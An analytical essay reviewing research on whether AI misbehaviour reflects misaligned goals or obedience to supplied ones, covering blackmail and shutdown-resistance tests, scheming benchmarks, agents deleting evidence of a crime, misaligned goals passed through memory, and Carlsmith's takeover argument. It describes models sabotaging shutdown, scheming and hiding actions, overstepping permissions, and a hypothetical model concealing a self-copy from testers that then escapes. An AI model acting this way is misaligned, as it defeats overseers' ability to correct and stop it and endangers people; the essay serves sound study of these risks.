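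A shorter account from Anthropic, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test and never blackmails. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran versions of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some responses were cut off for length partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

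So the 96 per cent figure does not describe current models, but the new scores may provide only limited reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail after training on the near-copies, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

Some models still misbehave in new scenarios. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. The agent was given a job and two or three easy tasks, with no deadline and no command to succeed at all costs. While working, it came across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and a chance to respond improperly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero, and the reported gap was 62 percentage points.

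They also checked each model's written reasoning to see whether it noticed the threat, noticed the opening, recognised that using the opening would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Some harmful behaviour occurred without all four. They treat harm as a failure of values when all four are present, and as a possible lack of ability or a sign of unfaithful written reasoning when only some are. Someone deciding whether an agent was misaligned or obedient should also consider that it may not have understood what it was doing. Another AI model did the scoring, so the finer distinctions are less certain than the large differences between models.

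### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage their own shutdown. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and partway through received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, and sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

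Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the model had been asked both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. They ran a similar set-up on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times per condition, and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. This is a stricter standard than Palisade's, which measured sabotage. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs without advance warning and in 84 per cent of runs with a warning. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time.

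The model still complied every time when the researchers added that it would be wiped and replaced, which should have triggered a survival drive if it had one. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after the last problem, when they had no task left to protect.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe this as a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, and say it provides little evidence that the models were pursuing an agenda of their own. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Some resistance remained when Palisade tried to clarify its instructions, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that Palisade's prompts worked less well than theirs. At least one of Palisade's researchers agrees that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour, so the two groups disagree less than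 the headlines suggested.

I think their reply defeats the idea that these tests revealed an innate wish to survive, but it is less successful as reassurance. An agent can resist shutdown because it values its own existence, or because it can't finish its task once switched off. The experiments count against the first explanation and fit the second well, but in either case a shop owner in variant D would be stuck with an agent that won't stop. The warning to allow the shutdown was also already fairly clear, yet Gemini failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of runs. In 89 per cent of those runs, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. An owner can add a line giving shutdown priority only if he foresees the conflict, and shutdown is unusually easy to foresee.

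In April 2026, Fortune reported on "peer preservation" in a University of California study, where models acted to keep other models from harm. A desire to finish their own task wouldn't explain this either. The researchers suggested that it might come from patterns in human writing or from "something resembling AI solidarity", the kind of phrase that Summerfield and colleagues would like to see less often.

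### When the planted goal or order is itself harmful

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separates goals from pressure more clearly than any other study since Lynch and colleagues. The researchers built 400 scenarios around a harmless short task that the agent could complete honestly, then added an explicit long-term goal, pressure to succeed, both, or neither.

Without a long-term goal or pressure, five models from 2024 and 2025 schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs. Pressure alone, such as a threat to end the agent's contract, added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rate to 74 to 81 per cent for two Qwen3 models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and adding pressure to the goal changed little. Ruan and colleagues conclude that explicit goals are the strongest driver of scheming.

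But the goals they supplied were bad. In one scenario, an AI auditing a bank's security has the long-term goal of establishing persistent access and making the bank depend on it. An agent that tries to gain persistent access is following its system prompt, so obedience could account for most of the jump. Obedience doesn't explain the concealment, since such a goal doesn't necessarily include hiding the goal from the bank. The monitor labels a run as scheming only if it finds some sign of covertness, but it can be enough that the model describes a dubious step as routine.

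Two problems weaken the runs with neither goal nor pressure, which should be the best evidence against obedience as the explanation. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given both a goal and a hint, so the 400 scenarios were already known to invite scheming. The second problem is the monitor. On a sample that people had labelled, it reached 83.03 per cent accuracy, 83.03 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, which is possible only if it labelled every run as scheming. The check therefore provides almost no information about false alarms, and the baseline rate depends on those. I would trust the large difference between having a goal and not having one, but put little weight on the baseline rate of 22 to 32 per cent.

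In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, April 2026), a study of AI agents and corporate crime, a human orders the harmful act. The study told 16 models that they were monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. Their primary goal was to protect the firm's profitability, they were to obey the chief executive, and they could delete messages that might create liability. Each model then read messages from an employee who had found evidence of fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive in the basement, and was now bleeding and asking for help. The chief executive wrote that he had dealt with the employee permanently and asked the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

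Each model faced this scenario ten times. The agents complied in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they reasoned openly about the fraud or violence before suppressing the evidence. Seven models complied every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

Rivasseau calls this a failure of alignment, and by the developer's-intent test it is one. But the agent is aligned with the chief executive, so from his side it is variant A, a harmful order carried out faithfully. Rivasseau used the same prompt throughout, so the study can't separate the effects of the profit goal, the instruction to obey and the chief executive's direct request. He also notes that the models may have realised they were being tested. The results do show that a supplied goal doesn't compel a model. Sixteen models had the same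 goal, and whether they followed it to the point of covering up an apparent murder presumably depended on their training.

Two of the models that refused had overstepped in the earlier studies. Claude Sonnet 4 never deleted the evidence, yet Kutasov and colleagues caught it sabotaging research for its own assigned purposes. o3 disobeyed the chief executive, but it also disobeyed Palisade's warning to accept shutdown. If a general tendency to obey explained the results, the models that resist a criminal order should overstep least in the other tests. With ten runs per model in a single scenario, this is only suggestive, but it points to separate dispositions for whose orders a model will refuse and how far it will go for a task it has accepted.

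### Harm from ordinary requests

An experimenter can also leave out the planted goal. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They began with ordinary tasks from an existing benchmark and had another AI system make small changes to the wording, run the agent, look at the result and try again. They required every version to stay realistic and innocent, and there was no threat, attacker or secret objective.

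In one task, the agent had to set up an account with limited privileges on a machine that people log into remotely. When the instruction was slightly reworded, the agent turned on password logins for everyone on the machine, which made the whole system easier to attack. The search method found a harmful result from Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5 per cent of its starting points in operating system tasks, and for 60.8 per cent in tasks involving several applications. These figures measure how often a persistent search finds a wording that leads to harm, and ordinary users would encounter such results much less often.

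Jones and colleagues count only cases where the agent's written reasoning shows that it deliberately took the harmful step, which excludes plain mistakes such as clicking Delete instead of Save. The agent took that step because it had misread an ambiguous request. Jones and colleagues call these cases failures of goal alignment, although they contrast their work with research that assumes a model has motives of its own. On Christiano's definition, many of the cases would be errors by an agent that was trying to help. "Obedience" doesn't quite describe them either, because the agent did more than anybody asked.

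These results weaken the assumption that a model will use harmful means only if it has a strong goal or faces a threat. The agent in variant B might use them with only a vaguely worded request and a payment account, even if its owner never demanded growth at all costs.

### Goals that survive in memory

Most of these experiments last one session, and the goal disappears with the prompt. A standing goal has to last longer and can change over time. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of this "goal drift", followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). All the agents drifted from the goal in their system prompt, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period or came under adversarial pressure. This seemed to happen partly because the agents increasingly continued patterns in the text as it grew longer.

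Newer agents keep to their assigned goals better than older ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had the goal of maximising profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent ones kept to it under pressure. But when they were given a record of earlier work in which a weaker agent had drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. How well a model generally prioritised its system prompt over lesser instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist this drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* also notes that an agent that never drifts has dangers of its own. Such an agent would, for instance, keep pursuing a bad goal.

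*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) studies memory that an agent writes for its successors. In the first of two sessions, a misaligned system prompt gives an agent a goal that it can't act on, perhaps because it lacks permission to delete files. It can, however, add notes to a memory that survives into later sessions. In the second session, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task reads the notes and can take the harmful action. Das and colleagues counted a success only if the first agent wrote down the goal and the second carried it out.

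The experiments tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, from rewording a user's emails without permission to copying the model itself to an outside server. When the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly, the goal passed to the second agent and led to the harmful action in 58 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described only what the agent believed and cared about, the rate was 18 per cent. No model pursued the goal when an ordinary prompt replaced the misaligned one.

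That control clearly shows that the models did not already have these goals. The 18 per cent is harder to interpret. Another model rejected any values-only prompt that told the agent to pursue the goal or save it to memory, but Das and colleagues then used an automated search to find the prompt that best produced the behaviour, and ran their tests with it. One of the resulting prompts describes an agent that is slow to accept that anything is impossible, notices when two unremarkable capabilities combine into something more, and keeps notes on what its environment permits. This comes close to an order to break out of a sandbox. Das and colleagues present their findings as proof that such propagation can occur, and do not claim that it would occur this often by itself.

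The second agent is more relevant to the question of obedience, because nobody gave it a bad goal and it had no way of knowing that a misaligned agent had written the notes. It treated them much as the shop's agent would treat its file of standing instructions. Many of these agents seem to have followed the notes mechanically. The second agent attempted the harmful action in 32 per cent of runs in which the opportunity was missing or unsuitable, whereas an agent that had made the goal its own would presumably have waited for a better moment. However, in 53 per cent of the successful runs with an explicit goal, its visible output didn't reveal the harmful action to the user, which resembles scheming.

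A note can still affect an agent many sessions later. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario with up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. The memory grew considerably in eight combinations, and in five of those eight the harmful action was about as frequent at the end as at the start. The goal faded in the three most harmful scenarios. In one of these, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning for later sessions.

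Removing the notes is difficult. Das and colleagues compared defences across 156 combinations of model and scenario. With no defence, a goal passed from one agent to the next in 71 per cent of runs. An AI auditor that read each note before it entered the memory cut this to 34 per cent, and worked better against plainly harmful notes than against those that resembled a policy or a lesson learned. Taking away the memory tool cut the rate to 11 per cent rather than to zero, because agents wrote the goal into ordinary files instead.

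If the shop owner's agent wrote "complaints work on the rival" in its file in March, an agent reading the file in June might take that for the owner's policy. The owner supplied the goal of growth and an earlier session supplied the means, so the agent that sent the threat might only be following instructions.

### Runs that would separate the readings

The simplest test is to remove the goal and leave the rest of the scene intact. A model that misbehaves only out of obedience should then stop. Lynch and colleagues removed the goal but kept the threat of replacement, and most models still blackmailed. Das and colleagues replaced the whole misaligned prompt, and the misbehaviour stopped. These results don't conflict, because the experiments removed different things. Das and colleagues changed several parts of the prompt at once, so their result doesn't show which one mattered.

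The next step is to state limits on how the model may pursue its goal. If a model crosses a limit that it clearly understood, obedience to the goal no longer excuses it. The Hugging Face agents did something like this outside any planned experiment on the question. The limit has to be fairly general, because telling an agent not to blackmail Kyle tests only whether it can follow one more instruction. "Do nothing that the owner would object to if he knew of it" is a better test for the shop. An agent will sometimes honestly misjudge what the owner would object to, so the experimenter also needs to ask it separately whether he would object to a threat. If the agent says yes and sends the threat anyway, no rewording of the goal would fix that failure.

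Changing the content of the goal also helps. Ruan and colleagues could give their bank auditor a harmless long-term goal of the same length and urgency, such as improving the clarity of its reports. If the agent still tried to secure lasting access, it would be seeking something the goal didn't ask for. If it stopped, the agent in the original experiment was mostly doing as told. Similarly, changing the AI's name, as Kutasov and colleagues did, tests whether the model is responding to the goal or to the kind of story it seems to be in.

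Experimenters can also vary who supplies the goal by putting the same sentence in the system prompt, a colleague's email, a memory note or a stranger's website. Obedience should depend on the source's authority, so a model is obeying the operator if it follows the sentence only when it comes from the operator. A model that follows the sentence from any source does not distinguish the people it works for from anyone else. Das and colleagues' second agents come close to this, although an agent has some reason to trust its own memory.

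One experiment can combine these tests with a manageable number of runs. Two goal contents, three sources, and limits either stated or left out make 12 conditions, and two more without any goal make 14. At 100 runs each, that is 1,400 runs per model for one scenario. Zhang and colleagues ran 875 per model for their main results.

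## The power-seeking argument when the goal comes from a person

None of the experiments tested whether a model would try to take control of a country or an economy. The power-seeking argument concerns harm on that scale. Carlsmith breaks it into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can check, one premise at a time, how much the argument depends on the AI having a goal nobody intended.

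### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that, by 2070, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines roughly as an event that drastically lowers the value of any future humanity could realistically have. He assigns each premise of his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability (2021) | Product so far |
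|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
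| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not change the six original figures. He treats all of them as tentative, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

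*Threat Model Literature Review* suggests that multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises may make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to put any single claim near 100 per cent. Carlsmith knows of this problem and also tried a version with three premises. It also gave about 5 per cent, but he doesn't find that very reassuring because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

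A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". The 5 per cent estimate therefore does not cover cases in which an operator wants power and an AI gets it for him.

### Power gathered for somebody else

The instrumental convergence argument is about what would help a system achieve its objective, so it applies equally whether the objective came from an accident in training or from an instruction that someone typed.

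Carlsmith lists five such aims, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. An agent with a supplied goal has the same reasons to want capability, technology and resources, though the money may go to its owner. Its reasons to protect its survival and its goals depend on how it is aligned. A dynamically aligned agent, whose goals follow its owner's, has no reason to resist if he shuts it down or changes its goals, but it does have a reason to stop a rival or the police from switching it off. A statically aligned agent may resist its owner too, like the agent in variant D of the shop.

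By Carlsmith's definitions, an agent that faithfully gathers power for its operator need not be misaligned. He imagines that Bob, who wants only to maximise paperclips, builds an agent called Fred with the same goal. As long as Fred keeps trying to make paperclips, he is fully aligned with Bob, though everyone else might reasonably be afraid of them both.

Many supplied goals give an agent little reason to seek much power. Grace notes that someone who cares mostly about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. An order for 200 reviews by Friday is similar. "Keep revenue growing" has no deadline, but that doesn't make conquest a good plan either. Grace imagines very capable AI systems that maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". In that scenario, people buy astonishing amounts and wonder whether it is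 too much, but killing everyone is never the best strategy. The legal limit matters a good deal here, because somebody has to include it and the agent has to respect it.

### What changes in each premise

The premises about possibility and incentives are easier to satisfy when a person supplies the goal. The person can provide some of the strategic awareness, so the AI needs less. Carlsmith's 20 per cent doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will perform most tasks without together forming a strategic planner. A person who wants power could direct such a collection himself.

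The alignment premise changes most. An operator with bad intentions benefits when alignment succeeds, at least if the system is aligned with him, so the harm no longer depends on alignment being difficult. It would still be a mistake to delete Carlsmith's 40 per cent for this premise, which would raise the product to about 13 per cent, because he chose the later probabilities on the assumption that alignment had proved difficult. The argument also needs a new premise, that someone with access to a powerful enough system wants power over everyone else and tries to get it.

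Carlsmith gives no figure for that, but he says in a footnote that he would feel "substantially better" if people could reliably align AI systems with the intentions of their designers. He apparently thinks a world with obedient AI is safer than one without it, even though some people would give it bad orders.

Carlsmith doubts the trillion-dollar damage partly because warning shots, meaning smaller failures, could lead people to act in time, and partly because people have incentives to avoid such an expensive mistake. Those incentives are weaker for an operator who intends the harm, since the damage is not a mistake and other people bear most of the cost. People may also learn less from warning shots when there is a culprit, since a government can jail him and leave the systems as they were. On the other hand, the police know how to deal with a criminal and may act faster than they would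 over a puzzling malfunction.

In the next premise, "nearly all of humanity" becomes everyone except the operator and the people he chooses to keep around. He is in some ways easier to resist than a rogue AI. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems may lack the "return address" that makes mutual deterrence work, whereas a person can be arrested, threatened or bargained with. But a president or a billionaire starts with money, authority and loyal staff, which a rogue system would have to steal or earn.

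The last premise becomes less certain. Carlsmith's 95 per cent estimate concerns disempowerment that nobody chose, by systems with problematic objectives. If a person ends up in charge, the outcome depends on what that person wants and whether anyone can ever remove them.

### What holds a human operator back

People who might use AI to gain power face several obstacles that a rogue AI would not face in the same form.

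A person has limited attention. The GTG-1002 operators had to approve each stage of their attacks and check the results, some of which Claude had invented. Someone running a far larger operation can't read everything, so he has to slow the operation down, require his approval for fewer stages, or have another AI do the checking. The last two options let the operation grow, but he will know less and less about what it does in his name.

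Most people also want ordinary things. Grace would like some good romance, and she grants that ruling the universe might help if it took no effort, but it would take an absurd amount. Carlsmith replies to a similar objection that people's behaviour depends on how much effort is required. Most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Cheap, capable agents reduce the effort a person needs to gain wealth or power. An agent with a standing goal may also keep pursuing an ambition after its owner has lost interest in it.

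Fear of punishment restrains people with worse aims. Grace observes that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. This deterrence works because other people can find out and are strong enough to respond. It will work less well if AI hides who gave the orders, or if the operator's systems are better than the investigators'.

The need for accomplices is probably the most important obstacle, because detection and punishment both depend heavily on other people. A large crime or a coup needs many participants, and any of them may refuse, leak or testify. Carlsmith notes that a rogue AI would find automated factories, weapons and laboratories much easier to control than ones that need human workers. The same is true for a human, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about coups relies on a leader replacing soldiers and officials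 with AI.

This obstacle could weaken without anyone planning it. Robert Wiblin summarises an argument by the computer scientist David Duvenaud that once AI can do everything people do, but more cheaply, citizens would be a cost to their governments and could do little except campaign for a larger share of what AI produces. Governments that restricted civil liberties might gain an advantage over those that didn't. In Duvenaud's account, people could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

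AI systems can also refuse to help with a crime, and the models in Rivasseau's study differed in whether they would cover up a murder. Among a thousand human employees, someone will probably report wrongdoing, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to behave much more alike, so a single company's training decisions could determine whether the whole workforce objects. Copies do sometimes behave differently, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, though none of them alerted a human.

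Grace mentions one more obstacle, distrust of AI. Employers can't easily verify an AI system's values, so she expects them to prefer people with simpler tools wherever trust matters. A person planning a coup needs trust more than most employers do, and he has a reason to wait if he is unsure whether his AI agents will obey at the decisive moment. Better alignment techniques would remove that reason, which is another form of the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

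### People with tools, services and companies

Grace and the engineer Eric Drexler both doubt that AI has to take the form of agents that outclass people. Grace says that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest tools, not with people alone. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than somebody using the image generators available at the time. If people keep getting tool versions of each new capability, the gap may stay small for important tasks. She argues that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to offset, for instance by subsidising human involvement, though she doesn't claim that people would stay ahead.

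One commenter replied that if AI is better than a human, two AIs will beat a human working with an AI, and that people would become a "third wheel" when AI systems improve themselves. Another argued that an AI only slightly better at business could out-compete most people almost at once. Grace's calculator comparison implies that these replies are strongest for fast work with many small decisions and weaker for large, one-off decisions.

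Even if Grace is right, her argument gives us little reason to worry less about ambitious people. If a person with tools can do almost as much as an agent, someone who wants power doesn't need an agent. She also expects the proceeds of AI work to go to the systems' owners, since the systems don't need wages. This makes it harder for AI systems to accumulate power, but it leaves the power with the owners.

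Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing bounded tasks, which people can direct and combine. On this view, people can have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues long-term aims of its own. Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments are directed at self-improving or "unbounded" agents. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need those, and the planner in his imaginary company was a set of separate services. He also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that customers want agents because they would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions.

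Carlsmith still takes seriously the possibility that strategic agents aren't uniquely useful. It accounts for much of his 20 per cent doubt about incentives, and he writes that it would be a substantial comfort if true. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, operators left agents working while they were away, which suggests that Branwen was right about demand, at least among attackers. The cases don't show that a set of services couldn't have done the same job.

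If Drexler is right, we have less reason to fear that AI will develop ambitions, because people still set the strategy. But the same arrangement could give a person with a harmful strategy a set of obedient services, much like the makers of Stuxnet but with far more tools.

Companies are a useful comparison because they have long combined human goals with more capability than any individual has. Grace restates the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that it seems to prove too much. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and they seek power, but people don't generally consider them an existential threat. She allows that this may be because the people who make up corporations can rein them in, or because corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough. In that case, she says, the argument about AI should mention those reasons.

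They are also things that AI would change. A company whose staff are AI systems has fewer people inside it to object, and it may be smarter and more coherent. Carlsmith similarly says that human values and limits constrain corporations in ways that would not apply to fully non-human ones. The good record of corporations is therefore weak evidence about how a company with one owner and no human employees would behave.

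Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Would a human takeover be worse?

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, but he calls the piece a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

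Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, and life still sometimes does. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI closely during training and mostly reward decent behaviour. But the relevant comparison is between the AIs and the people that would actually seize power. He is much less certain about the values of future AIs than about those of people, so the worst AIs might be worse than the worst humans.

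Davidson then partly withdraws this point. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on its willingness to cooperate and accept limits than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. A human who takes over is likely to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and may be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

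Davidson's main worry about his conclusion is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done. An AI driven by, say, a dislike of falling behind schedule might make little worthwhile use of the future. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack gives this worry some support, since training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a task's limits. Davidson also concedes that a ruler with secure power and great material abundance would have less reason to mistreat people.

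The comparison changes when a person and an AI act together. Davidson gives great weight to competence because a foolish human ruler might make enormous mistakes, for example in handling threats. He grants that a human who followed AI advice would avoid them as well as an AI would, so this disadvantage largely disappears. If the AI simply obeys, its good values don't help either. The outcome then depends mostly on the operator's character and on how long his rule lasts, and AI systems could keep pursuing his goals after he dies.

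### Whether the risk moves or doubles

AI Impacts, the organisation that published Grace's post, lists a "human non-alignment argument" among the arguments for AI risk. The argument is that AI may help some people bring about futures closer to what they would choose, and that these futures may be catastrophic by most other people's values. AI Impacts gives two objections: human values may be fairly similar, perhaps after long reflection, and the argument applies to anything that empowers humans. The second objection is partly right, since electricity and printing also empowered bad people, but they didn't remove the need for accomplices, and AI might. Similar values would help only if the person in charge reflected on them.

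So the human-AI bundle doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument. Where AI obeys, the risk moves to the operator, and where it doesn't, the original risk remains. A simple model shows how the two combine. Let *a* be the probability that alignment with operators works, *T* the chance of an AI takeover if it fails, and *M* the chance of a human takeover if it works. The total risk is then

(1 − *a*)*T* + *aM*

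With invented values of 20 per cent for *T* and 5 per cent for *M*, raising *a* from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the total from 12.5 to 6.5 per cent, while the human part rises from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent. So those who say alignment reduces the danger and those who say it increases misuse could both be right. Better alignment would raise the total only if *M* were larger than *T*. If Davidson is right that a human takeover is worse than an AI takeover, each probability should also be weighted by how bad the outcome would be. With these numbers, a human takeover would have to be more than four times as bad as an AI takeover for better alignment to be harmful on balance.

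The model treats alignment as all or nothing. It assumes that people can't misuse a misaligned system and that everyone can tell whether alignment worked. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes a scenario of Paul Christiano's in which training produces a system that seeks influence. While the system has little influence, its best strategy is to do what its overseers want. An operator who relied on such a system to seize power would think it was loyal, and might learn otherwise only after he had replaced everyone who could have helped him stop it.

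## Mixed cases and the proposals for a separate category

When someone tries to seize power with an AI that only pretends to be loyal, the person and the AI both help cause the resulting disaster, and neither could have caused it alone. Cases like this have led several writers to doubt that misuse and misalignment are the right categories. David Krueger blames incentives for most of the danger. Richard Ngo would mostly stop asking whether humans or AIs are in charge of a group that is seizing power. Other writers list concentration of power as a separate danger.

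### Bob and the business AI

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a man called Bob who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it, and he will struggle without it. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe in the distant future. The systems gather resources and influence, but their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper. They eventually put everything in the universe into a host of thriving 21st-century companies.

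Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its creators did not, and accident as one that those in power did not want but that happened through error. She finds some of each in Bob's case. The strange values that won were the AI's, but they won only because people like Bob knowingly chose them. The technology's makers or legislators may also have let Bob decide by accident. She thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange corner case.

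Bob doesn't quite meet her definition of misuse, though. He wants a good business and accepts the loss of the future, which other people will bear. He is more like the shop owner in variant C, who didn't order a threat but did nothing to prevent one, except that Bob has a fairly good idea of what is coming. The AI is also hard to classify, because it gives Bob what he wanted but is misaligned with everyone who lives later.

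### Four systems in 2028

A forum writer who wanted to show that autonomy comes in degrees invented four AI systems, all set in 2028.

One AI system trades for a financial firm, which has told it to use only the money it was allotted. It obeys, but it can also see much of the firm's data, and some of its most profitable strategies would be illegal for a human, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. Nobody notices, because its reasoning is opaque and the people who review its trades look only for obvious violations. The writer considers this close to a badly specified goal, and almost certainly negligence by the firm. The case resembles variant B, except that the shop's agent could recognise a threat, while the trading system may not know that what it does is illegal.

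Another system works for a group that wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. The group orders it to keep the project secret and to present a plan before carrying it out. The system thinks of kidnapping an official, but it isn't sure this would work, so it arranges a rehearsal. It hires a cab company, forges emails to lure an arbitrarily chosen person to a meeting with a friend, and tells the contractors that they are helping with a surprise birthday party. The victim ends up locked in a rented room with a disabled phone. The system reports that the plan is feasible. The group thinks a kidnapping would be too dangerous, so it switches the system off and deletes its records. Nobody else knows that the victim is in the room without food or water.

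The writer calls this an accident during misuse, which is apt, but different parts of the harm have different origins:

- The group wanted to blackmail a government, which is misuse.
- It did not want to abduct a stranger, and it had asked to see the plan first, so the rehearsal was an unsanctioned means. The system might reply that checking feasibility was part of developing the plan.
- The lies to the contractors followed from the order to keep the project secret.
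- The victim is in mortal danger because the shutdown worked and the group destroyed the only record of what the system had done.

The harm continues in this case because the system stopped, whereas in variant D it continues because the agent won't stop. The writer also notes that the same initiative might count as clever service if the group had really been planning a birthday party.

In the third story, a laboratory's safety testers ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model has read about such attempts, so it hides its work and plants a copy that will start running later. The testers overlook the new file and report that the model failed. Days later the copy escapes. Its instructions are to be autonomous, and it reasons that it must be malevolent because most countries have banned autonomous AIs, so it starts hiding and gathering resources. The writer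 considers this much less of an accident than the kidnapping, because the model did what the testers told it to do. But the testers were trying to find out whether the model could do it, and they presumably expected to be watching if it did, so what they had authorised was a supervised attempt.

The builders of the last system tell it to be self-aware and to choose its own goals. It picks goals that seem harmless, such as making money and reducing its own failure rate, and its builders approve the models it creates to supervise itself. Three months later, they rarely hear from it except in video calls from an avatar, and they no longer know how to send it instructions. They keep quiet because their company is receiving large dividends. Eventually, a wave of takeovers leaves the system in control of almost all the capital on earth.

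According to the writer, the builders intended everything in this story. That seems too strong, since they can't have intended each goal the system would choose and presumably didn't mean to lose contact with it. But the case does make it hard to say what counts as a supplied goal. "Choose your own goals" is a supplied goal, so in one sense the system is obedient whatever it does next. Under Paul Christiano's definition it might even be aligned, at least while its operators still want it to do as it likes.

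### A failed dictator and ChaosGPT

Rob Bensinger raised another mixed case in reply to Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Someone tries to become dictator but fails to align his AI. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because what a person wanted to do with an AI doesn't matter if he is completely unable to do it. The events and the outcome would look much like those of any other accident.

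This reasonably describes how the story ends, but it leaves out the earlier period, when the AI may have helped the man remove the people who could have stopped them both. A developer might have prevented everything that followed by refusing him access, and his intentions would have been the reason to refuse.

Only one of these cases happened. In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps, set up an agent called ChaosGPT. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user ran it in "continuous" mode, in which it was supposed to keep going until it succeeded, so these were standing goals.

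ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapon available and learned about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers who liked such weapons. It also recruited a second AI agent to do research. When that agent said it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and tell it to ignore its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it ran on GPT-3.5, which was no longer OpenAI's best model.

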